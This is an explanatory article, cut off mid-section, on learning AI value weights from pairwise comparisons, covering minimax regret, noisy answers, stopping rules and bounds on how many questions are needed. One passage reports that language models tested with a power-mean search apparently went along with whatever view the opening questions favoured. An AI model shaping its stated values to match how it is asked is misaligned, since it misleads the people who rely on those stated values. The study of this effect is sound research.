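# Learning an AI system's value weights from few questions, and what noisy or tired answers do to the result

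## What are value weights, and how can answers reveal them?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, usually so that another person or a machine can decide on their behalf. AI systems need it because people's values conflict. An assistant can protect its user's data more strictly or save the user more effort, but past some point it cannot do both. To choose, it needs value weights, which are numbers for how much each value, such as privacy, matters relative to the others.

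Two kinds of method use people's comparisons of options. Incremental elicitation asks questions one at a time, chooses each based on the earlier answers, and stops once it can settle on an option. Reward modelling fits a model, usually a neural network, to a very large set of comparisons and then uses the model to score an AI system's outputs. Incremental elicitation takes far less of people's time, but each answer affects its result more, and people answering questions about their values contradict themselves, make mistakes and get tired. Whether a short series of questions can still work despite these errors depends first on what a single answer reveals.

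### Linear utility

An option is anything the system could choose. A criterion is a respect in which options differ, and in what follows the criteria are values. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the ratings of option x on n values, and w₁, …, wₙ for the weights. Linear utility multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1.

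Suppose an assistant must adopt one of four data-handling policies, each already rated from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) on privacy and on convenience. The ratings below come from a toy problem about sandwiches in Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* (2021), with privacy in place of flavour and convenience in place of price. The two weights add up to 1, so if privacy has weight w, convenience has weight 1 − w.

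| Policy | Privacy | Convenience | Utility | Best of the four when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | 9 | 9 − 4w | w is below 0.5 |
| P2 | 10 | 0 | 10w | w is above 0.7 |
| P3 | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4w | never |
| P4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | w is between 0.5 and 0.7 |

A person with w = 0.6 scores the policies 6.6, 6, 6.4 and 7, and so prefers P4. P3 is not the best policy at any weight, even though no other policy beats it on both values.

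Only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking. Weights of 6 and 4 would make every score ten times what it is with 0.6 and 0.4, leaving the policies in the same order, so making the weights sum to 1 is only a convention. The ratio works like an exchange rate. Moving from P4 to P2 gains 3 points of privacy and loses 7 points of convenience, so it is worthwhile only to someone who values a point of privacy more than 7/3 points of convenience, which is the same condition as w above 0.7.

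The weights also depend on the scales used to score the two attributes. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) treats them as scaling constants, which make scores comparable once each attribute runs from 0 at one fixed level to 1 at a better one. If someone changed the privacy scale from 0–10 to 0–100 and the person's judgments stayed the same, a privacy-to-convenience weight ratio of 3 to 2 would become 3 to 20. "Privacy matters more to me than convenience" therefore has no definite meaning until one knows how much of each is at stake.

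Adding up weighted ratings is an assumption which, according to Ha and Haddawy, holds under uncertainty if and only if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the separate probabilities for each attribute, not on how the attributes combine. For example, one coin toss might decide between policies rated (10, 10) and (0, 0) for privacy and convenience, and another between policies rated (10, 0) and (0, 10). Under linear utility, both tosses are worth 5, whatever the weights. Someone who prefers the second toss because it always provides either privacy or convenience does not have a linear utility. A more general form can describe such a person, but it may need a constant for every combination of values. With ten values, that means up to 1,023 constants instead of ten.

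AI researchers mostly accept the simpler form for practical reasons. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses only linear weights to keep the result simple and interpretable. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply linear weights to agents that act over many steps. Each step earns a separate reward for each value, and the weights combine those rewards into one. Their algorithm asks people which of two courses of behaviour better fits a single named value, and also which they prefer overall. It learns the ratings from the first kind of answer and the weights from the second. The researchers assume that members of a society nearly agree about what a value means but differ in how much it counts. Learning weights from the four policies is easier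 still, since their ratings are already given.

### One answer, one cut

Before the person answers any questions, w could be anything from 0 to 1. We then ask them whether they prefer P4 or P2, which is called a pairwise comparison. If they pick P4, then 7 must be at least 10w, so w is at most 0.7. If they pick P2, w is at least 0.7.

The same step works for any number of values. A preference for x over y means

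w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) ≥ 0.

The ratings are known numbers, so this is a linear inequality in the weights. With three values, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With more values, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional solid, and the cuts are still flat. The part left after all the cuts is the consistent set, which contains every weight vector that agrees with every answer so far. A new answer can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Because the set has flat sides, linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can search it exactly.

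Suppose the person now compares P4 with P1 and again picks P4. Then 7 is at least 9 − 4w, so w is at least 0.5. The two answers together narrow the consistent set to values of w from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Why not ask for the weights?

Adam and Destercke think it "makes little sense" to ask people for w directly. One reason to agree is that a number like 0.6 means something only relative to the rating scales, and few people keep those scales in mind. The 2025 review *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* objects to direct rating and to dividing up 100 points because people rarely do either in everyday life and neither has much theory behind it.

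Medical researchers have compared the two methods on the same patients. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave 307 people with lung cancer both tasks in random order. In one, each patient chose twelve times between two hypothetical treatments that differed on five attributes, including the chance of surviving five years and the risk of extreme tiredness. In the other, patients ranked the improvement from worst to best level on each attribute, then rated each improvement from 0 to 100. Survival had the largest weight in both tasks, but its share of the total was 59 to 63% when inferred from choices and only 31 to 33% when patients rated importance directly. A 2023 comparison among diabetic patients, *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, found a wider gap. The most important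 feature of a glucose monitor had 14.9 times the weight of the least important when weights were inferred from choices, but only 1.4 times when patients stated them.

This flattening can change a decision. For example, a person's choices might imply w = 0.8, which gives P2 a score of 8 and P4 a score of 7. If that person says 0.6 when asked directly, the assistant will adopt P4 instead.

Still, neither medical study had access to the patients' true weights, and choices may exaggerate the differences between weights. A person who simplifies a hard comparison by looking at one attribute will seem to care about almost nothing else. There is also good evidence that people know their weights better than the case against asking implies. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes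 or films described by nine attributes, then report how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The average correlation between reported weights and weights fitted to the choices ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 in one of the studies of homes. A correlation can be high even when the reported weights are too similar to one another, but the average absolute errors were also small, between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the participants had just made 100 choices, and people without that practice may report their weights less accurately.

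Morris and colleagues also found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. This counts against both stated weights and comparisons, because both assume that choices are made using a weighted sum.

Comparisons can be useful even if people know their own weights. A comparison resembles the decision the system will actually have to make, and people can answer it without understanding a weight scale. However, it gives less precise information than the matching question Ha and Haddawy describe, in which the person adjusts the level of one attribute until two outcomes seem equally good. A correct answer to a matching question gives the exact ratio of two weights, while a comparison shows only which side of a line the weights lie on.

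### Noisy answers

The cut treats every answer as certain, and people are not that reliable, least of all when the options are close. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, note that answers about medical outcomes are most trustworthy far from the point of indifference and most error-prone right around it. The usual way to build this into a model is the Bradley-Terry form, which makes the probability of preferring x to y a logistic function of the difference in utility:

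P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A 1-point lead in utility raises the better option's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course points out that when utility is a weighted sum of the ratings, this model is logistic regression on the differences between the options' ratings, so standard methods can estimate the weights. Reward models commonly use the same formula but compute utility with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

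Under this formula, an answer changes how likely each weight is but rules none out. The person in the earlier example picked P4 over P2. Someone with w = 0.6 would do that 73% of the time, and someone with w = 0.9 only 12% of the time, so the answer favours 0.6 by about six to one. The cut would have ruled out 0.9 permanently, but with this formula later answers can still raise its probability.

The overall size of the weights didn't affect the ranking, but it does affect these probabilities. Doubling both weights doubles every gap in utility and raises the 73% to 88%. A common remedy is to keep the weights summing to 1 and multiply the gap by a separate number for how decisively the person answers. As that number grows, the formula approaches the clean cut. The formula describes response noise, which is random error around fixed weights. A person whose weights shift from one answer to the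 next has preference noise, which a formula with a single set of weights does not represent.

### Choosing well, or learning the weights

The weighted sum comes from multi-attribute utility theory, a part of decision analysis that Keeney and Raiffa set out in 1976. AI researchers borrowed the theory, and most of their systems required a complete utility function before any reasoning could start. Ha and Haddawy objected to this requirement in 1997, using the example of a holiday planner that can discard most packages because the destination is cold or has no diving, without asking the user how much travel time good diving is worth. Their system alternated between eliminating inferior plans and asking the user about a trade-off, and it stopped when the user was content with the remaining plans.

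*Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) traces incremental elicitation back to 1984. By then, decision analysts had begun to use constraints on trade-off weights to see whether they could already make a decision, but according to *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001), they generally lacked an automatic way to produce the next question. Boutilier and colleagues proposed one in which each answer adds a linear constraint on the weights, and the system looks for the question that most reduces minimax regret, a measure of worst-case loss. In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues had taken a probabilistic approach to a prenatal testing problem with more than 70 possible outcomes. They considered it virtually impossible to find a patient's exact utilities, so they stopped asking questions when the expected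 loss from the current recommendation was small enough. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compares several procedures for reducing regret with as few questions as possible.

These researchers wanted to make a good decision, which is a different aim from learning the weights themselves. Benabbou and Perny distinguish between gathering just enough information to solve one decision problem and trying to obtain a full picture of someone's preferences. The first usually takes much less effort. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives two reasons. Some outcomes cannot occur in the case at hand, so their utilities are irrelevant, and other information would improve the decision too little to justify the effort of collecting it.

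In the four-policy example, two answers settle the choice of policy but leave the weight uncertain by 0.2. They place w between 0.5 and 0.7, and P4 is at least as good as every other policy throughout that range. Further questions about the same four policies may not narrow the weight much. All six pairs of policies have their point of indifference between 0.5 and 0.75, so people with w = 0.1 and w = 0.4 would give identical answers about every pair if they answered without error. This does not affect the choice of policy, since P1 is best for both.

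The remaining uncertainty about w matters when the menu changes. A fifth policy that rates 9 on privacy and 4 on convenience would have a utility of 4 + 5w, which beats P4 when w is above 0.6. The two answers that were enough to choose from the old menu don't show whether w is above 0.6.

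## How does a system know that a choice is settled?

In the four-policy example, two answers settled the choice because P4 was at least as good as every other policy at every weight still possible. A system can test for this directly, but the test gives only a yes or a no, and the person may run out of patience before the answer is yes. Minimax regret, the most utility the person could still lose under the safest available recommendation, is more informative. The choice is settled when this value reaches zero.

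The statistician Leonard Savage wrote about the minimax regret criterion in 1951 as a way of deciding under uncertainty. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applies it to a system's uncertainty about what its user wants. Regret here means lost utility, not how the user feels.

### From one pair of options to a whole menu

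Let W be the consistent set. The pairwise max regret of adopting x when y was available is the largest amount by which y could turn out to be better:

PMR(x, y; W) = max over w in W of [u(y) − u(x)].

The max regret of x is its pairwise max regret against its worst rival on the menu:

MR(x; W) = max over y of PMR(x, y; W).

Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any option offers, and the option that offers it becomes the current recommendation:

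mMR(W) = min over x of MR(x; W).

Before any answers, the privacy weight w could be anything from 0 to 1. If the system adopts P4 and the person would have been better off with P2, the loss is 10w − 7, which reaches its maximum of 3 at w = 1. The same calculation for every pair gives this table, whose figures match those in Adam and Destercke's sandwich problem.

| Policy adopted | Against P1 | Against P2 | Against P3 | Against P4 | Max regret |
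|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| P2 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| P3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| P4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

P4 has the smallest max regret, so the system would recommend it if it could ask no questions. Whatever the person's weights, P4 scores within 3 points of the best policy.

Each entry in the table is the solution to a small linear programme. The unknowns are the weights, the quantity to maximise is w₁(y₁ − x₁) + … + wₙ(yₙ − xₙ), and the constraints are those that define the consistent set. Since everything is linear, a maximum always lies at a corner of that set. The example has only one free weight, so the corners are the two ends of an interval and it needs no solver. A menu of m options takes m(m − 1) programmes per round, which is 12 here. The system then only has to find the largest number in each row and the smallest of those.

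Some menus are too long for this, such as the nearly 62 billion possible car rentals in one of Boutilier and colleagues' test problems. Their method starts with a short list of rivals and finds the option with the lowest max regret against that list. It then searches the whole menu for the rival that gives this option the most regret. If that rival causes more regret than any on the list, the method adds it to the list and repeats both steps. If not, the result is exact. For the car rentals, seven rivals were enough and the calculation took 40 seconds.

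### Asking about the recommendation and its worst rival

The system still needs a way to choose questions. The current solution strategy, which Boutilier and colleagues proposed, takes the question straight from the regret calculation:

1. Compute the max regret of every option over the current consistent set, and recommend the option with the smallest.
2. If that smallest value is within a tolerance fixed in advance, stop and adopt the recommendation.
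3. Otherwise, find the rival that gives the recommendation its max regret.
4. Ask the person to compare the two.
5. Cut the consistent set according to the answer, and return to step 1.

In the example, the system recommends P4, whose worst rival is P2, so the first question is whether the person prefers P4 or P2. Take someone with w = 0.9, for whom the four policies score 5.4, 9, 7.6 and 7. They pick P2, which implies w is at least 0.7. No other policy beats P2 in that range, so P2's max regret is 0 and questioning ends after one answer. The system has found the right policy for this person, even though it has only narrowed w to between 0.7 and 1.

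Someone with w = 0.6 picks P4 instead, which leaves w between 0 and 0.7. The system now recommends P1, even though the person just picked P4, because P4 could still be 2 points worse than P1 (if w is 0), while P1 can be at most 0.8 points worse than any other option. With a tolerance of 1, the system would stop here and adopt P1, which is 0.4 points worse for this person than P4. With a tolerance of zero, it has to continue. P2 and P4 tie as the options that could beat P1 by the most. If the system asks the person to choose between P1 and P4, they pick P4, which narrows w to between 0.5 and 0.7 and reduces P4's max regret to zero.

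Boutilier and colleagues explain why this pair makes a good question. If the person prefers the recommendation, the answer rules out the weights under which it did worst, and its pairwise max regret against the rival drops to zero. If the person prefers the rival, minimax regret may not fall, but the answer usually removes a large part of the consistent set.

Either answer also leaves at least one possible weight vector. While minimax regret is above zero, some weights in the set favour the rival. Others must make the recommendation at least as good, because a rival that was better at every remaining weight would have a lower maximum regret and would itself be the recommendation. The strategy therefore never asks a question whose answer could contradict earlier ones. The drawback is that a mistaken answer produces no contradiction that might reveal the mistake.

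### Why minimax regret never rises

Adam and Destercke give a short proof that minimax regret cannot go up when an answer narrows the consistent set from W to W′.

For any pair of options, PMR(x, y; W′) is the maximum of the same quantity as PMR(x, y; W), taken over fewer weights. A maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over all of it, so no pairwise max regret rises. The max regret of x is the largest of these numbers, and since none of them has risen, neither has the largest. Finally, let x* be the recommendation before the answer. Then

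mMR(W′) ≤ MR(x*; W′) ≤ MR(x*; W) = mMR(W).

The first inequality holds because mMR(W′) is the smallest max regret of any option, x* included.

This result is about the worst case, and the person's actual loss can still go up. Before the first question, the system would have given the person with w = 0.6 their best policy, P4. After their answer, it would give them P1. Minimax regret fell from 3 to 0.8, while their actual loss rose from 0 to 0.4.

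The guarantee that matters to the person, that their loss never exceeds the current minimax regret, holds only if they make no mistakes and their utility has the form the system assumes. Otherwise their real preferences may lie outside the set consistent with their answers. The proof that minimax regret falls doesn't need these assumptions, because it uses only the fact that the set keeps shrinking, which happens whether or not the answers are right. So after a mistake, the reported regret keeps falling even though it no longer limits the person's loss.

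Assuming the wrong form of utility can do the same, even when the person answers truthfully. Adam and Destercke also consider people who weight an option's ratings by which is worse and which is better, regardless of which value each rating belongs to. Suppose someone puts 0.2 on the worse rating and 0.8 on the better one. P1 to P4 then score 8.2, 8, 7.2 and 7. This person truthfully picks P2 over P4, and a system that assumes linear utility stops and reports a regret of zero, although P1 is better for them than P2. The loss here is only 0.2 points, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will stay that small.

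### Question counts in simulations

Boutilier and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users who always answered accurately. They asked whether one component of the user's utility was above a given number, a yes-or-no question that a system can rephrase as a choice between an outcome and a gamble. In the car-rental problem, averaged over 45 trials, minimax regret fell from about 18% of the best achievable utility to below 2% after 80 questions and almost zero by 160. In a house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations and 160 utility parameters, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

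The current solution strategy did much better than always halving the widest remaining range, because halving spent questions on combinations that no available product offered. Limiting the calculation between questions to five seconds produced questions virtually as good as those from the full calculation, which took 83 seconds per question for car rentals. The researchers expected the strategy to work well with pairwise comparisons too, but did not test that.

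Benabbou, Leroy and Lust (2023), in *RIGA*, did use pairwise comparisons, again guided by minimax regret. Their method tries many possible settings of the person's preferences, finds a good solution for each, and asks the person to compare those solutions. It asked at most 25 questions to choose a route through 300 cities with seven objectives. They report that an earlier method needed 30 to 60 questions on a smaller problem with 150 cities and six objectives. Their method gives a weaker guarantee, however, because it is a heuristic and never compares its choice with every possible route.

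Regret can also guide questions about tasks with many steps. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied systems that know how their actions change the situation but do not know how much the user values each action in each situation. The system has to choose a plan, which gives an action for every situation it might reach. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. The recommended plan was already close to the best one before the fiftieth question, so a system that keeps asking until it has proved its plan is good may ask about twice as many questions as it needs to find a good plan.

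The proof still did not require the system to learn all the rewards. When regret reached zero, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halving the widest range each time cut that total to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action.

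These counts come from problems with dozens or hundreds of unknowns, so they are weak evidence of how many questions a system would need to learn a handful of value weights.

### Settled on one menu, open on another

One answer from the person with w = 0.9 was enough to settle the choice on P2. Adding the fifth policy from the earlier example, with utility 4 + 5w, reopens the choice. That policy beats P2 whenever w is below 0.8, and the system has only narrowed w to between 0.7 and 1, so P2's max regret rises from 0 to 0.5.

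Removing an option can have the same effect. If P2 is no longer available, the choice is mainly between P3 and P4, and P3 is better when w is above 0.75. On the original menu, P3 was not the best policy at any weight, so the system did not need to find out whether this person's w was above 0.75.

While minimax regret is above zero, adding an option can change which of the old ones the system recommends. For the person who picked P4 over P2, w lies between 0 and 0.7 and the system recommends P1. If we add a policy rated 10 on privacy and 5 on convenience, P1's max regret rises to 2.3 while P4's stays at 2. The system then switches from P1 to P4, even though the new policy has a max regret of 4 and is not recommended itself. Decision theorists have long objected to minimax regret on these grounds, and Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It matters most for systems that stop asking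 questions before regret reaches zero, because at zero the recommended option is the best at every remaining weight and the objection no longer applies.

The person's answers carry over to the new menu as long as the rating scales and the person's values have not changed. If w was at least 0.7 before, it still is. So a system should store the answers as well as the recommendation, and recompute minimax regret whenever the menu or the ratings change. An assistant that adopts one data-handling policy and keeps it may never need to do this, but one that faces different options every day may have to keep asking questions.

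A system can instead learn the weights accurately enough to choose from any menu. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, took this approach because the outcomes a transplant system can achieve change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. They asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes that did not have to be achievable under any current policy. If the answers are accurate, their method finds weights close enough to the true ones to limit the error in the utility of every possible outcome on their scale.

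A similar guarantee holds for the privacy example. An error in w changes the utility gap between two policies by at most 20 times the error, because each policy's privacy rating minus its convenience rating is between −10 and 10. If the estimate of w is within 0.05 of the truth, the policy that looks best is therefore at most 1 point worse than the real best, on any menu with ratings from 0 to 10.

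### Other stopping rules

The table below compares minimax regret with other rules for two people who answer without error. The first question is P4 against P2 under every rule except the one that halves the range of w with each question.

| The system stops when | Questions if w = 0.9 | Questions if w = 0.6 | Loss if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimax regret is zero | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| minimax regret is below 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
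| it has asked one question | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| the range of w is at most 0.1 wide | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| one policy has beaten each of the others directly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| the next question would gain less than 0.2 points on average | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Narrowing the range of w takes the most effort and requires the system to invent options. For the person with w = 0.6, all six comparisons between the real policies would leave w anywhere from 0.5 to 0.625, which is still too wide. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) identifies the main challenge as designing questions that shrink the consistent set efficiently, which gets harder as the set gets smaller. Zilberstein and colleagues found that their cut-based method could stall when they wanted high accuracy, so they switch to a different procedure after at most 30 questions. The extra effort makes sense only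 if the weights will be used for many decisions.

Requiring one policy to beat each of the others directly also takes more questions, because the system draws no conclusions about pairs it has not asked about. But the system doesn't need to assume linear utility. It would have asked the person who weighted worse and better ratings to compare P2 with P1, and found that P1 was better.

With a fixed budget of questions, everyone knows in advance how long the questioning will take, but the same number can be enough for one person and too few for another. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated noisy answers to questions about 11 or 15 options, scoring each option directly instead of through value weights. Their rule stopped when the estimated probability of losing more than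 5% was no higher than 10%, or when the number of extra questions reached twice the number of options. It saved 11 to 36% of those extra questions. But when they gave a fixed budget at least as many questions on average, their rule found the best option significantly more often in only one of six settings, one with the least noise. The fixed budget never did significantly better. So stopping at the right moment may matter less when answers are noisy, though the simulations were not designed to isolate the reason.

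Between 30% and 72% of the runs in those simulations ended at the question cap without meeting the 10% standard. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore have the system report why it stopped. Any system with a cap needs to do this, because users otherwise can't tell whether a recommendation met the standard or the system ran out of questions.

The last rule in the table compares the benefit of another question with the burden it puts on the person. To calculate the benefit, the system needs probabilities for the person's weights. Suppose it treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Without asking anything, it can achieve an expected utility of at most 7, from either P1 or P4. Asking the person to choose between P4 and P2 raises this to 7.87. With probability 0.7 they pick P4, and the system can adopt P1 with an expected utility of 7.6. With probability 0.3 they pick P2, which then has an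 expected utility of 8.5. If answering a question is as bad for the person as losing 0.2 points of utility, this one is worth asking. Once they have picked P4, no further question can add more than about 0.11 points on average, so the system stops and adopts P1. In the worst case, P1 is still 0.8 points short of the best policy.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the probabilities. A designer who was sure that w lay between 0.5 and 0.7 would have adopted P4 without asking anything. Boutilier and colleagues argue that reasonable probabilities are often hard to obtain for a wide range of users, and that a good average is "cold comfort" to someone who gets a bad result. They mention procurement clients who wanted a guarantee about how much more money they might have saved. Critics usually call minimax regret too cautious because it counts weights that hardly anyone has as fully as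 common ones. Boutilier and colleagues reply that regret falls to very low levels after relatively few questions. Their simulations took 80 to 160 questions, which they consider reasonable for high-stakes decisions but perhaps too many for ordinary consumer choices. A system can also use probabilities to choose its questions and minimax regret to choose the option.

The effort a question takes depends on what the person has to think about. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) notes that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes, so most of its questions vary a few attributes and hold the rest fixed. *QUIVER* (2026) describes a method that picks the type of question that gives the most information for the effort. The person either compares two outcomes or adjusts one objective. By default,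 the method counts an adjustment as 15% more effort than a comparison, so an adjustment has to provide at least 15% more information. In simulations, adjustments remained the better choice until they were counted as about twice as much effort.

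## How many questions does it take, in theory and with real people?

In the privacy example, four questions narrowed the privacy weight w to a range less than 0.1 wide. That problem had only one unknown, since the convenience weight was 1 − w. A system that weighs six values has five unknowns. If people judge by a weighted sum, the number of questions grows in proportion to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of values and ε is the largest acceptable error in the weights. Doubling the number of values roughly doubles the number of questions, and each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about as many additional questions as the one before it.

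### Why the number grows slowly

Suppose a system has narrowed each of five unknown weights to a range and now has to halve all five ranges. Halving them creates 2⁵ = 32 smaller regions in which the true weights could lie. A yes-or-no question can at best rule out half of the remaining regions, so the system needs at least five more questions. Halving the ranges again takes at least another five.

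Zilberstein and colleagues turn this kind of counting into a proof that no method can do better in the worst case. If two weight vectors are far enough apart, a single estimate cannot be accurate for both, so they must lead to different answers somewhere along the way. The number of weight vectors that are this far apart is at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1). A question has at most three answers (x is better, y is better, or neither), so Q questions allow at most 3^Q different series of answers. It follows that

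Q ≥ (d − 1) log₃(1/ε) + a constant that does not depend on ε.

With six values, making the weights ten times as accurate raises this minimum by about ten questions.

A system can get close to the minimum by working out one exchange rate at a time. Suppose there are six values, each rated from 0 to 10. Five comparisons are enough to find the value with the largest weight, if each option scores 10 on one value and 0 on the rest. Every other weight is a fraction of the largest. To find the fraction for privacy, the system asks the person to choose between 10 points of privacy alone and 5 points of the most important value alone. The answer shows whether the fraction is above or below one half, and the next question tests one quarter or three quarters. Five answers narrow each fraction to a range 1/32 wide, so the whole procedure takes 5 + 5 × 5 = 30 questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions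 From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an algorithm that Zilberstein and colleagues call attribute-wise binary search. It needs on the order of d log(d/ε) questions, which is nearly the fewest possible.

Other methods cut through the middle of the whole consistent set instead of taking one weight at a time. Marketing researchers have used such methods for two decades without a proof that the set shrinks to a single point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the set thin in one direction and long in another. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) prevent this by asking questions in rounds. Each round makes one cut per unknown weight, all at right angles to one another. They prove that every round reduces the width of the set by at least a fixed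 proportion, so a designer can calculate in advance how many questions will be enough. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes. In their experiments with linear utility, the new method converged about as well as the older method, so its main advantage is the guarantee of convergence.

### When the system cannot choose the questions

These small numbers depend on the system choosing what to ask. Ge and colleagues also study a learner that receives pairs of options from a source it does not control. Such a learner cannot in general recover the weights from a reasonable number of pairs, even if every answer is correct. The menu of four policies is a simple example, since no comparison between its policies distinguishes w = 0.1 from w = 0.4.

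Predicting answers to further pairs from the same source is easier. If the answers contain no errors, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is now the share of wrong predictions. This growth is still much faster than log(1/ε), since halving ε doubles the number of pairs instead of adding a few. Response noise can make even prediction impractical. Ge and colleagues show that the number of pairs needed can grow exponentially with 1/ε if the source supplies only pairs with nearly equal utility, because each answer is then close to a coin toss.

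These results apply to unfavourable sources of pairs. Earlier work on the Bradley-Terry model showed that a learner can estimate the weights efficiently if the pairs are varied enough. Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can also recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise, if it can choose the pairs itself.

### Without a weighted sum

Monotone utility, meaning that more of any value never makes an option worse, is a weaker assumption than linear utility. Almost everyone would accept it about their own values, but it is too weak to keep the number of questions small.

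Suppose there are ten values, and a person accepts an option only if it does well on all five values in at least one group that the person considers sufficient. There are 252 possible groups of five, and the person may consider any of them sufficient or not, so an answer about one group gives no information about the rest. That allows 2²⁵² different sets of preferences, and telling them all apart takes at least 159 questions with three possible answers each. With twenty values and groups of ten, it takes more than 116,000. A weighted sum avoids this problem because every answer restricts the same few weights, which apply to all options.

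Zilberstein and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the system only has to find the option with the highest total utility for two such people and does not have to learn either person's utility. In their proof, no option can do well on everything, so an option satisfies both people only if it matches a group that both accept. Looking for an item that appears on two people's private lists is a standard problem in communication theory, and the information they must exchange is known to grow in proportion to the number of possible items. Each comparison supplies at most 1.6 bits, so the number of questions grows exponentially with d.

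This is a worst case, and it matters most when there are many values. With six values there are only 20 groups of three, and 13 questions would be enough to meet the same counting bound. People with more finely graded preferences would need more questions, but the proof alone does not show that a study of six objectives had to assume linear utility.

Nor does utility have to be linear for questioning to be short. What matters more is how many unknown numbers it contains. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, consider a rule for adding up harm across groups of people, which has a single unknown number p:

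total harm = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the harms to each group, and the weights are already known, for example from the groups' sizes. When p is 1, the total is a weighted average of the harms. As p rises, the worst-off group counts for more, and in the limit only that group counts. Suppose two groups have equal weight, and one option causes harms of 10 and 0 while the other causes harms of 6 and 6. With p = 1 the totals are 5 and 6, so the unequal outcome is better. Above p = 1.36 the equal outcome is better. Someone's choice between the two options therefore narrows p to one side of 1.36, just as an answer about two policies narrows the range of w.

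Becquey and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for this search. With many equally weighted groups and p between a low value q and a high value r, the search takes on the order of log(log(r/q)/ε) questions, where ε is the largest error in total harm for any outcome. As with the privacy weight, halving the error takes about one more question.

Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and not on people. It needed at most 10 questions on average, and never more than 25, to reach an error of 0.0001. But the result depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models settled near the weighted average when the search began at p = 1, and gave more weight to the worst-off group when it began at p = infinity. The researchers suggest that the models were going along with whatever view the opening questions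 seemed to favour. A binary search ends with a precise number even if the answers do not come from any fixed value of p, so fast convergence is not evidence that such a value exists.

### Cutting and sieving in the heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights for deciding who receives a donor heart. US officials are reviewing the rules for this decision, and more than 100,000 people in the country are waiting for an organ. To set priorities for lungs, and potentially for hearts, the US transplant network has asked people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more. The researchers object that this asks about means instead of ends. Their participants compared results for the whole transplant system, and a computer then looked for a policy that would achieve the results people preferred.

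The six objectives were the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a heart within a year, the distance hearts travel, the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities, and the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match.

Their algorithm begins with a cutting-plane phase. It finds the analytic centre of the consistent set, a point well away from all the boundaries. It then constructs two hypothetical outcomes that someone with exactly those central weights would value equally. The outcomes differ in the direction where the weights seem most uncertain, so either answer should remove a large part of the set. The algorithm avoids extreme outcomes, such as one that is perfect on one objective and worst on all the others. This phase usually works quickly, but nobody can say in advance how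 many questions it will need.

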